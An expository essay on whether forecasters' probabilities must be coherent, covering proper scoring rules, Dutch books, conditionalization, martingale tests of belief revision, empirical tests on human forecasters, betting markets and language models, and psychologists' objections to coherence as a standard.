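Predd and colleagues treat the logarithmic score separately because it is infinite when an event the forecaster gave 0% happens, but the theorem still holds. They also show that it holds when each event has its own strictly proper score. So even if an incoherent forecaster cares ten times as much about A as about B, another forecast scores better by that weighting in every outcome.

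### From a penalty to a measure of accuracy

De Finetti gave the geometric argument for squared error in the 1970s as a second definition of coherence, alongside the betting definition, and showed that the two are equivalent. He treated the score as a penalty on the forecaster. This removes his worry that people would set betting prices strategically, because the forecaster has no opponent to second-guess and minimises the expected penalty by announcing their real opinion.

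Savage described the wider family of proper scores in 1971 but, according to Schervish and colleagues, gave little detail on whether they all separate coherent from incoherent forecasts in the same way. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley proved that, for a broad class of scores, a forecast is undominated exactly when a certain transformation of it is coherent. Predd and colleagues think the transformation makes the result hard to interpret, and their own theorem does not use one.

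In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce changed the purpose of the argument by treating the score as a measure of how far a person's degrees of belief are from the truth, rather than as a penalty imposed on the forecaster. A person who wants only to be accurate then has a reason to avoid being dominated. This was meant to avoid the betting argument's difficulties about money and preferences. Joyce listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should satisfy, instead of choosing a particular score, and proved that incoherent beliefs are dominated under every measure that satisfies them.

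One of Joyce's conditions is that if two sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. He defended this by saying that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue", meaning that if a change doesn't improve accuracy, going twice as far in the same direction shouldn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports the philosopher Patrick Maher's reply that this reasoning shows only that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. Maher found measures of inaccuracy that satisfy this weaker condition and all of Joyce's others, but for which the accuracy argument fails.

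Most later versions use strictly proper scores instead of Joyce's original list, and recent work has weakened the theorem's assumptions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew announced that the scores for the separate events don't have to be added up, and that any continuous strictly proper way of scoring the whole set will do. His proof had flaws, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss independently found correct ones. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) considers the set of all scores that coherent forecasts can get, and uses strict propriety to show that for every incoherent forecast, some score in that set is better.

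The assumption that the score is continuous is harder to drop. Schervish and colleagues construct a strictly proper score with a jump, and an incoherent forecast that no coherent forecast matches or beats in every outcome under that score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, identifies exactly which jumps allow this. Some jumps are harmless, including an extra penalty, even an infinite one, for giving 0% to the outcome that occurs.

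### Scores that reward incoherence

The argument also requires strict propriety. Suppose inaccuracy is measured by absolute error, the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives one third to each of "A wins", "B wins" and "neither wins" has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 in every outcome. A forecaster who gives 0% to all three has a total error of 1. The second forecast is incoherent because it rules out every possible result, yet it has a lower error than the coherent forecast whatever happens.

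The corrected forecast of 35%, 30% and 65% has a similar problem. It also has a lower absolute error than the original, by 0.05 in every outcome. But a forecast of 25%, 20% and 75% lowers the error by another 0.10 in every outcome, and it is less coherent than the original, since 25% and 20% add up to 45% rather than 75%.

Absolute error does this because it isn't proper. Predd and colleagues calculate that someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an error of 0.48 from announcing 60% and 0.47 from announcing 65%. Announcing 100% lowers the expected error to 0.40. For an event with a one-third chance, the best announcement is 0%, so a forecaster facing three such events should announce 0% for all three to minimize expected error.

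The philosopher of science John Norton thinks this dependence ruins the argument. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that closeness to the truth alone implies very little, and that the desired conclusion comes from a score chosen to produce it. His examples replace the power of 2 in the Brier score with other powers. All of these scores still improve as the forecaster gives more confidence to what happens and less to what doesn't. But even changing the power to 1.99 or 2.01 stops the best forecasts from being coherent.

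*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which exactly one of r events will happen and the forecaster gives them all the same probability. If errors are raised to a power n above 1, the best forecast for each event is 1 / (1 + (r − 1)^(1/(n − 1))). With three events and squared errors, this is one third. With cubed errors it is about 41%, for a total of 124%, and with a power of 1.5 it is 20%, for a total of 60%. With 28 events and a power of 4, the best forecast for each is 25%, for a total of 700%.

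Strictly proper scores avoid this, but Norton regards choosing them as circular. To test whether a score is proper, we calculate the expected score of someone who believes an event has probability p, giving weight p to the event happening and 1 − p to it not happening. These weights already assume that the probabilities of an event and its complement add to 1. Hedden raised the same difficulty about the idea of a fair bet.

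One defence of proper scores, given by Joyce in 2009, is that a good measure shouldn't rule out any coherent set of beliefs in advance, because each could be the right response to some evidence. Someone who knows that a die is fair should give each face one sixth. Under absolute error, giving every face 0% would always score better, which seems to be a fault in the measure and not in the person. Hájek doubts that this argument covers every case, because claims about chances may not have objective chances themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same doubt could apply to mathematical and ethical claims. Norton objects that the demand sounds modest but gives coherent beliefs a protection that no incoherent beliefs get, and that this is enough to settle the whole question.

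Another defence starts from frequencies. Ramsey wrote that if someone is always going to have the same confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best confidence to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Pettigrew and Robbie Williams turned this into a test of scores. If a person has to give the same probability to every event on a list, the most accurate choice should be the proportion of those events that happen. For a list of three events of which one happens, the best probability is one third under squared error, 0% under absolute error and 41% under cubed error. Pettigrew and Williams prove that the continuous additive scores that pass this test on every list are exactly the strictly proper ones. Norton would presumably answer that frequencies are additive, so any score designed to reward matching them is already biased towards coherence. That is true, but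 it is much more ordinary to want forecasts to match frequencies than to want them to be coherent.

A more practical defence is to evaluate a forecast by the decisions it leads to. Suppose someone who gives A a 40% chance is offered a $1 ticket on A at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys it whenever the price is below 40 cents. If A loses, this person loses 8 cents on average. If A wins, they make 18 cents less on average than someone who knew that A would win. These amounts are half the Brier scores for a 40% forecast, which are 0.16 and 0.36. Ben Levinstein, building on results by Mark Schervish, showed that averaging over decisions in other ways gives other strictly proper scores, and that every continuous strictly proper score comes from some average of this kind. The drawback of this defence is that it brings back the practical considerations that Joyce wanted to leave out.

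Norton is right that closeness to the truth doesn't by itself favour squared errors over cubed ones. The charge of circularity is less convincing. Strict propriety is a condition on how to score forecasts of one event at a time, and the theorem uses it to derive a rule about how forecasts for different events must fit together. The premises imply the conclusion, as in every valid argument, but the frequency and decision defences give some separate reasons to accept the premises.

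Norton also objects that adding up the errors is arbitrary, because it makes five errors of 0.1 as bad as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46. The proofs by Nielsen and Pruss avoid this part of the objection because they don't require the errors to be added. Levinstein's related worry remains, which is that the importance of being right about something can depend on what happens. For example, a forecaster may care about being right about B's chances mainly if B wins. Weighting the scores by this importance makes them improper, and the argument then fails.

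The dispute matters less for forecasters than for philosophers who want to show that everyone's beliefs must be coherent. Norton doesn't object to proper scores when people have already agreed to report probabilities, as Brier's meteorologists had. A forecaster in a competition that uses the Brier score can't defend 40%, 35% and 60% by saying that some other measure would have favoured them. Under the competition's rules, a coherent forecast would have scored 0.0075 better whatever happened.

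### Choosing among the better forecasts

Knowing that a better forecast exists isn't always a reason to switch to it, for example when the forecast affects the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind reader who controls whether an event happens. If you give the event 80% and its complement 10%, the mind reader makes it happen, and your total Brier score is 0.05. If you hold any other opinion, the mind reader makes the event happen when you give it 50% or less and prevents it when you give it more. The coherent correction to 85% and 15% would score better than 80% and 10% if the outcome stayed the same, but the mind reader would then prevent the event, and your score would worsen to 1.445. An election forecast that changes turnout could create a milder version of this problem, so the argument is safest when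 forecasts don't affect events.

The argument also compares forecasts on a fixed list of questions, since forecasters who could choose their questions could improve their scores without improving their forecasts. Someone who gives 50% to an event and 50% to its complement has a total Brier score of 0.50, and could reduce it to 0.25 by not answering the second question. Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes this gain, but the forecaster could then reduce the average by adding events that are certain to happen.

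Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a more serious objection in 2012. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and you give 70% to heads and 60% to tails. You are incoherent, and the nearest coherent forecast is 55% for heads and 45% for tails. Switching to it would improve your total Brier score from 0.45 to 0.405 if the coin lands heads, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it lands tails. But you would have to give up the 70% for heads, the one number you had good evidence for. The same is true of every other forecast that dominates yours, meaning that it scores better in both outcomes. Keeping 70% for heads and lowering tails to 30% would make you coherent, but that forecast scores 0.98 if the coin lands tails, so it doesn't dominate your original one. Easwaran and Fitelson conclude that being dominated may not make your beliefs irrational, if all the alternatives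 that dominate them fit the evidence less well.

Joyce and Pettigrew have both replied. One reply applies the dominance argument only to the opinions people have before they get any evidence, and relies on Bayes' rule to keep them coherent afterwards. This case also has a simpler answer. A coin with a 70% chance of heads has a 30% chance of tails, so your evidence shows that the 60% forecast for tails is wrong. By the known chances, your expected total score (lower is better) is 0.51 with the original forecast, 0.465 with 55% and 45%, and 0.42 with 70% and 30%. You should therefore change your forecast to 70% and 30%, which the evidence supports, rather than to 55% and 45%, which is guaranteed to score better than the original.

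Aaron Bronfman first pointed out a further difficulty: different proper scores can select different better forecasts. If someone gives an event 1% and its complement 89%, the nearest coherent forecast is 6% and 94% by the Brier score, but about 3.4% and 96.6% by the logarithmic score. The second forecast beats the original in both outcomes on the logarithmic score, but if the event happens it does worse on the Brier score, with a penalty of 1.87 against 1.77. Bronfman argued that if several scores are legitimate, and every alternative could do worse on at least one of them, an incoherent person might reasonably keep their original forecast. Pettigrew responded by arguing for a narrower set of legitimate scores, while Joyce thinks the original argument can hold without this restriction.

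The problem doesn't arise in the election, at least for these two scores. A forecast of 35%, 30% and 65% beats the original on both scores in every outcome, even though the nearest coherent forecast by the logarithmic score is roughly 34.9%, 30.2% and 65.1%. The problem also doesn't arise for anyone who knows in advance which score a competition will use.

The forecaster could therefore have improved on 40%, 35% and 60% whatever the result, but the guaranteed gain of 0.0075 is a poor guide to how far off the forecasts are. Suppose the polls strongly support the 40% and the 35%, and the forecaster typed the 60% by mistake. By the probabilities that the polls support, the original forecasts have an expected total score of 0.6775. The coherent correction to 35%, 30% and 65%, which improves the score in every outcome, lowers this to 0.67. Changing only the 60% to 75% lowers it to 0.655, an expected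 improvement three times as large, but the forecaster would need to know which number was wrong.

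## Conditional forecasts, Bayes' rule and revisions over time

People who say forecasters should obey Bayes' rule may mean that conditional and unconditional forecasts made at the same time must be consistent with each other, which is part of coherence. Or they may mean that when evidence arrives, the new forecast must equal the old forecast conditional on that evidence. A forecaster can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and the second is harder to defend.

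### Conditional forecasts made at one time

Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 10% chance of defaulting on its debt this year. The forecaster also thinks a rating agency has an 80% chance of downgrading the company next month if it is going to default, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of a downgrade followed by a default is then 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the chance of a downgrade without a default is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the chance of a downgrade is 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the chance of default given a downgrade should be 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, but the forecaster puts it at 70%.

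As in the election, arithmetic doesn't show which number is wrong. The 70% would fit if the prior were 37% instead of 10%, or if the agency downgraded only 4% of the companies that don't default. The error may well be in the 70%, though, because people often give too little weight to the prior, a bias psychologists call base-rate neglect.

De Finetti priced conditional forecasts with bets that are cancelled if the condition fails. This forecaster will pay 70 cents for a ticket on default given a downgrade. If the agency downgrades the company, the ticket pays $1 if the company defaults and nothing if it doesn't. If there is no downgrade, the seller refunds the 70 cents.

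Because of the refund, holding this ticket is the same as holding a $1 ticket on "downgrade and default" together with a ticket that pays 70 cents if there is no downgrade. By the forecaster's other probabilities, those are worth 8 cents and 0.74 × 70 = 51.8 cents, or 59.8 cents in total, so the forecaster has paid 10.2 cents too much. The only price consistent with those probabilities is $0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 cents.

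An opponent can collect the 10.2 cents without taking any risk. The opponent makes four trades, with fractions of a ticket where necessary:

- sells the forecaster 1 ticket on default given a downgrade, at $0.70
- buys 0.3 tickets on a downgrade given default, at $0.80 per ticket
- sells 0.7 tickets on a downgrade given no default, at $0.20 per ticket
- buys 0.38 tickets on default, at $0.10 per ticket

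The table shows what the opponent makes on each trade, in dollars.

| Outcome | Default given downgrade | Downgrade given default | Downgrade given no default | Default | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, default | −0.300 | +0.060 | 0 | +0.342 | +0.102 |
| Downgrade, no default | +0.700 | 0 | −0.560 | −0.038 | +0.102 |
| No downgrade, default | 0 | −0.240 | 0 | +0.342 | +0.102 |
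| No downgrade, no default | 0 | 0 | +0.140 | −0.038 | +0.102 |

De Finetti's scoring test extends to conditional forecasts. The forecaster gets the usual squared error if the condition occurs and a score of zero if it doesn't. Schervish and colleagues prove that the betting and scoring tests agree for these forecasts too, under any continuous strictly proper scores that meet mild assumptions.

In the example, a coherent forecaster could put the probability of default at 16%, the probability of a downgrade at 84% given default and 12% given no default, and the probability of default given a downgrade at 57%. These forecasts score better than the original ones whatever happens.

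| Outcome | Original total score | Coherent total score |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, default | 0.940 | 0.915 |
| Downgrade, no default | 1.140 | 1.127 |
| No downgrade, default | 1.450 | 1.411 |
| No downgrade, no default | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The guaranteed improvement again changes every number, so the conditional forecast stays far above 31%.

Checks like this are useful because many conditional forecasts are never scored. If the agency doesn't downgrade the company, nobody will find out whether 70% was a good forecast, but a coherence check still shows that it conflicted with the other three.

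### New forecasts after evidence arrives

Now suppose the forecaster corrects the 70% to 31%, the agency downgrades the company, and the forecaster announces 70% anyway. Each day's forecasts can be coherent on their own, but the forecaster has broken conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns a piece of evidence, and nothing else, should adopt their old probability given that evidence as their new probability. If the forecaster had also heard that the finance director had resigned, the rule would no longer require 31%.

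The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Before the opponent knows whether there will be a downgrade, he pays the forecaster 30.8 cents for a called-off ticket on default given a downgrade. If there is no downgrade, the refund cancels the trade. If there is one, the opponent sells the forecaster a ticket on default at the new price of 70 cents and makes 39.2 cents whether or not the company defaults.

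To profit even if there is no downgrade, the opponent also sells the forecaster a ticket today that pays 39.2 cents if the downgrade happens, at its fair price of 0.26 × 39.2 = 10.2 cents. If the downgrade happens, the payout cancels the opponent's 39.2-cent profit, so the opponent keeps the 10.2 cents either way. The forecaster's sure loss is the same as before. Skyrms later proved the other half of the argument, that nobody can exploit a coherent forecaster in this way if the forecaster plans to conditionalize.

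In a 2006 argument based on accuracy, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditionalizing is the plan for responding to evidence with the best expected score, if the score is strictly proper and the expectation uses the forecaster's present probabilities. Here, a forecaster who conditionalizes moves to 31% after a downgrade and to 2.7% otherwise, for an expected Brier score of 0.075 on the default question. Moving to 70% after a downgrade raises the expected score to 0.115, which is worse than the 0.09 expected from ignoring the agency and staying at 10%.

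In 2020, R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew used dominance to remove the reliance on present probabilities. They add the score of today's forecasts to the score of tomorrow's forecasts under the plan. If the plan isn't to conditionalize, some other combination of forecasts and plan has a better total in every outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 26% chance today that a company will be downgraded and an 8% chance that it will be downgraded and then default, and plans to announce a 70% chance of default if the downgrade happens. The total squared error is 1.484 if the company defaults after a downgrade, 1.044 if it survives one, and 0.074 if there is no downgrade. A forecaster who says 22% and 14% today, and plans to announce 14/22, or about 64%, after a downgrade, has lower totals of 1.480, 1.033 and 0.068 in the same three cases.

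Critics answer that changing your mind is not the same as contradicting yourself. Christensen pointed out in 1991 that an opponent could also make a sure profit from a husband and wife who disagree, by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other. This doesn't show that either spouse should adopt the other's opinion, and it's not obvious why people should defer to their own earlier opinions any more than to a spouse's.

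The best reply is that all three arguments concern the plan a forecaster has today. Someone who sells the called-off ticket for 31 cents while planning to pay 70 cents for the same bet after a downgrade has two conflicting attitudes at one time. I find this convincing, but it narrows the conclusion. None of the arguments applies to a forecaster who has no such plan, sees the downgrade, thinks again, and decides that the 20% was much too high. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stressed, an opponent can't exploit someone who follows no rule, because the opponent doesn't know in advance which side of the bet to take. Forecasters need the freedom to revise in this way, since they often discover that they had misunderstood a question.

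In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a related requirement, the reflection principle. Your probability today for an event, conditional on your giving it 70% tomorrow, should be 70%. Today's forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts you might make tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to make each one.

Reflection has clear exceptions. In one of Christensen's examples, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you confident you can fly, but that gives you no reason to be confident now. William Talbott pointed out that forgetting causes the same problem. You are certain what you ate tonight, and you know that in a year you won't be, but you shouldn't lower your confidence now. The principle is more plausible for people who expect to learn things, interpret them sensibly and remember what they knew. Someone who follows a question for a few months and keeps notes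 is roughly in that position.

### Predictable revisions

Such a person may expect to revise a lot, but the expected value of their next revision is zero. If they expected to revise upwards on average, they should have raised the forecast already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Conditionalizing on the downgrade gives forecasts with this property, since 0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%. If the forecaster instead plans to jump to 70% after a downgrade, the average is 20.2%, 10.2 points above today's forecast.

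Testers rarely know everything a forecaster learned between two forecasts, so they usually can't check a single revision against the old conditional forecast. They can still check whether many revisions follow a pattern.

The expectation in the rule is the forecaster's own, but a tester can only average over what actually happened. A coherent forecaster with mistaken beliefs can make predictable revisions, for example by starting each year too optimistic about every company and cutting the forecasts as bad news comes in. A pattern in the revisions is therefore evidence that something went wrong, but not proof of incoherence.

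The economist William Nordhaus applied a test of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. These were forecasts of quantities and not probabilities, but a forecaster who uses all the available information shouldn't make predictable revisions to those either. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found that revisions were positively correlated with earlier revisions in 50 of 51 tests. An increase tended to follow an increase, as if the forecasters absorbed news a little at a time. (An average of several forecasters can show the same pattern even if each of them is coherent, because they may read the news on different days.)

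### Movement and uncertainty

A newer test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the forecast's squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecasts form a martingale, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

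In the default example, the forecaster who conditionalizes has an expected movement of 0.26 × 0.208² + 0.74 × 0.073² = 0.015. Uncertainty falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.075, which is also a drop of 0.015. The forecaster who would jump to 70% has an expected movement of 0.098 but an expected fall in uncertainty of 0.016, so this forecaster moves about six times too much.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). If the revision is unpredictable, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero. The difference is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves further away. The test therefore detects forecasts that drift towards or away from 50%, but it can't detect any error in a revision that starts at exactly 50%.

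A forecast of candidate A's chances that keeps swinging between 50% and 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its movement with every swing. Each swing up lowers uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.21, and each swing down raises it back to 0.25. After ten round trips from 50%, the movement is 0.80 and the forecaster is no more certain than at the start. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% expects a total movement of only 0.25 by the time the result is known.

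A few such swings do not prove that the forecasts are incoherent, however. Adapting an example from Augenblick and Rabin, suppose A and B are the only candidates left and take turns giving speeches, and a gaffe ends the speaker's campaign. When A is about to speak, A's chance of winning is 50%. There is a 2/7 chance of a gaffe, which would cut it to 0%, and otherwise it rises to 70%. When B is then about to speak, there is a 2/5 chance of a gaffe, which would raise A's chance to 100%, and otherwise it falls back to 50%. Before each speech, the probability-weighted average of A's possible new chances equals A's current chance, yet the probability of going from 50% to 70% and back is 5/7 × 3/5 = 3/7.

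A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% can expect at most about a 43% chance of one round trip, an 8% chance of three in a row, and a 1 in 4,800 chance of ten. A long run of swings in a single record would therefore be suspicious if the tester had decided in advance to look for it. But someone who searches thousands of records for strange ones will find some that are due to luck.

Augenblick and Rabin also give limits that apply to any path. If a forecast starts at 50%, its total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. More complicated proofs lower the cutoff to 2.69 and then to about 2.07, which it would still take 52 swings of 20 points to reach. There is no similar cutoff for too little movement. The forecast for a politician who can lose only by making a gaffe might start at 50% and rise by a tiny amount every day until the politician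 wins, with almost no squared movement.

### Forecasters, a betting market and a baseball algorithm

Luck averages out over many records. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers could update their forecasts at any time, and the organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters moved too much.

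Typing errors could cause some of the excess movement, because a wrong number adds movement when the forecaster enters it and again when the forecaster corrects it. But to explain the excess, the typical error would have to be about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which the authors find implausible. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait, since its correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

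Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rule. Across 286,257 sporting events, they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding the smallest trades. Traders who overreact may cancel one another out or lose money to those who don't, but the study can't show which.

The third case was an algorithm that the baseball website Fangraphs uses to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play. Its forecasts moved 7% too little. The algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, so it is well calibrated, but it can leave out how a game reached its present state. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because someone who ignores all earlier evidence and forecasts only from the latest piece can be perfectly calibrated. Their forecasts will keep swinging back and forth without becoming more certain.

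The earlier problem of mistaken beliefs seems less serious for this test than for some others. In simulations with 100 records, the test flagged forecasters who overreacted or underreacted to evidence a little over 60% of the time. When a forecaster's only fault was starting at 60% instead of the correct 50%, the test flagged them 6% of the time, about as often as it wrongly flagged faultless forecasters. A simpler test of whether forecasts drift in one direction detected the wrong starting point 52% of the time. So the volunteers' excess movement probably reflects how they handled evidence more than where they started.

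### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested both how well language models' conditional forecasts fit together and how the models revise their forecasts. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probabilities that models gave to short pieces of text. For example, they compared the probabilities a model gave to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned preferring "social observers". They separately measured the probability the model gave to that remark when the speaker was a fan of each author. These measurements can be used with Bayes' rule to calculate how far the remark should shift the odds.

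The models had up to 14 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. Larger models followed the rule more closely. The correlation between the expected and actual shifts rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But all the models shifted too little. The shifts in log odds for that Qwen model were about 48% of what its other probabilities required. In the default example, this would raise the probability from 10% to 18% after the downgrade, instead of to 31%.

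Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models computed the exact answer when they were given the prior and the evidence. This tests arithmetic more than judgement, because a forecaster also has to estimate the 10%, the 80% and the 20%, and can still contradict them when asked for the conditional forecast on another occasion.

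He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how six models, all now well behind the frontier, revised their views while reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions and academic papers. Another model estimated the probability expressed at each step. The score is the slope from a regression of each change in probability on the probability before it. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that a model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

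The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups where a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so a model that started at 90% would gain about 3 points per step relative to one that started at 10%. On contested opinions, it averaged 0.103. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in setups with steeper slopes.

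Random errors in measuring the models' forecasts probably don't explain the positive slopes, because such errors push the slope down. If one measurement is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower. This can make even a perfectly rational model appear to overreact.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this and got the opposite result from He and colleagues. Five frontier models chose simulated experiments in chemistry and biology and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. By both the regression and the movement test, the models overreacted to the data at every step, especially after the first batch. The results may differ because the models in the forecasting study had only their own reasoning to use, while the models choosing experiments received a stream of noisy results.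 Neither study shows that language models in general revise too little or too much.

A third test checks whether a model's probabilities change without new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. A model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so its average probabilities shouldn't change. In the plotted example, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

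Showing a model five of its own independent answers at the start reduced the drift but didn't always improve calibration. On one set of commonsense questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.64 to 0.43, while the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 13 to 20 points. The authors conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

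None of these tests can show whether a particular revision was good. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that was asked whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. Then it discovered that only prices after the market's creation counted, and cut its forecast to 58%, then 47%, then 45%. A coherent forecaster at 98% should fall to 58% or lower at most 5% of the time, so the record looks bad. But the revision was sensible given what the system had just read, and the more likely mistake was forecasting 98% before checking the rules.

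## The case against coherence as a standard of good judgement

Some psychologists think incoherence is weak evidence about how well someone reasons. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, would instead judge people by how well their methods work in the environment where they use them. Gerd Gigerenzer calls this standard ecological rationality. A forecaster meets it by using methods that predict well for the questions being asked, even if the resulting probabilities are incoherent.

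Their case rests on four claims:

- There is little evidence that incoherence costs people anything, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does.
- Useful strategies sometimes produce incoherence.
- Full coherence is often impossible to compute.
- Coherence matters only where it helps someone reach a goal.

They use "coherence" to cover rules about preferences and logical deduction as well as the rules of probability. Much of their evidence is therefore about what people want rather than what they expect.

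### Coherent forecasters who are ignorant or dogmatic

Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and failed to introduce timely treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but would have approved the treatment.

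HIV does cause AIDS, so the coherent person's total Brier score is 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2. The incoherent person's score is 0.0001. Making the incoherent person's probabilities coherent, by changing them to 99.45% and 0.55%, would lower that score by only 0.00004.

This example shows that coherence isn't sufficient for good judgement, which defenders of coherence can accept. They claim that incoherence is a sign of error, and the second person's probabilities are off by at least 0.9 percentage points in total. The example also compares a tiny inconsistency with an enormous mistake. With a larger inconsistency, such as giving 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 60% to its not doing so, a health minister might have acted on either belief.

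A test that rewards coherence can reward forecasters who know nothing about the subject. One easy way to be coherent is to answer 50% to every yes-or-no question. The probabilities of "A wins" and "A does not win" then add up to 100%, as they should. These answers are coherent because they give equal weight to one possible outcome and its exact reverse, in which every true statement becomes false and every false one becomes true.

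The trick of answering 50% to every question fails when the outcomes can't all be reversed. If A wins the election, "A wins" is true, while "B wins" and "neither wins" are false. Reversing all three would mean that B wins and that neither candidate wins, which is impossible. Answering 50% to each also makes the probabilities add up to 150% instead of 100%. On the three questions in the running example, answering 50% throughout leaves a residual of 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the forecaster who says 40%, 35% and 60%.

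Questions about conjunctions can also expose the trick, but one such question may not be enough. A forecaster can coherently give 50% to rain tomorrow, 50% to a train strike and 50% to both, if they think either both will happen or neither will. If the tester also asks about rain without a strike, another 50% is incoherent, because rain with a strike and rain without one would then add up to a 100% chance of rain, not the 50% already given.

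A more careful know-nothing could give one third to each of "A wins", "B wins" and "neither wins", and two thirds to "A or B wins". These forecasts are coherent and get a total Brier score of 0.667 whatever happens. If the polls support 40% for A and 35% for B, the forecaster who mistyped 60% for "A or B" has an expected score of 0.6775, which is slightly worse than the know-nothing's. Without the mistake, it would be 0.655. So in this close race the inconsistency harms the expected score more than the polls improve it, although the polls would improve it much more if there were a strong favourite.

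Dogmatism is even harder to detect. A forecaster who gives 100% to A, 0% to B and 100% to "A or B" can pass any further coherence check by answering as if A had won. If the polls are right, this forecaster's expected score is 1.2, far worse than the incoherent forecaster's. Adding more logically related questions won't reveal the problem, so the tester needs to know something about the election.

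### The search for a cost

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherence hurts people, beginning with money pumps. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pay a little for each swap, end up with the item they started with, and repeat the cycle, losing money each time. The search found 107 articles but no demonstration of a person being continually exploited in this way.

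They then looked at preference reversals. Offered a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. A trader can exploit this by selling them the second ticket at the price they put on it, swapping it for the first, and buying the first back for less. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lost money because of their reversals.

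In most of those four studies, people learned quickly. In one, reversals fell from 33% of choices to below 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds. In the one exception, reversals stayed about as common, though their average cost fell by 39%.

A search of 200 publications on another rule of choice found no demonstrated harm from breaking it. In studies of how people react to different wordings, the evidence of harm was little more than some negotiation exercises that affected course grades. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one new study worth a closer look.

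Bonini, Tentori and Osherson found in 2004 that people spread hypothetical bets in a way that broke the conjunction rule, which says that "X and Y" can't be more probable than X alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had reported a similar result with real payoffs in 1983. Arkes and colleagues say these two studies come closest to showing that such mistakes harm people, but that neither tested whether people would keep making the mistake once someone exploited it.

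The searches provide very little evidence about forecasts because they concern preferences. The first included the term "Dutch book", but only in combination with words for transitivity, so it could easily have missed studies of people exploited through their incoherent probabilities. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) later described the searches as covering the conjunction rule too, but the original article lists no search for it.

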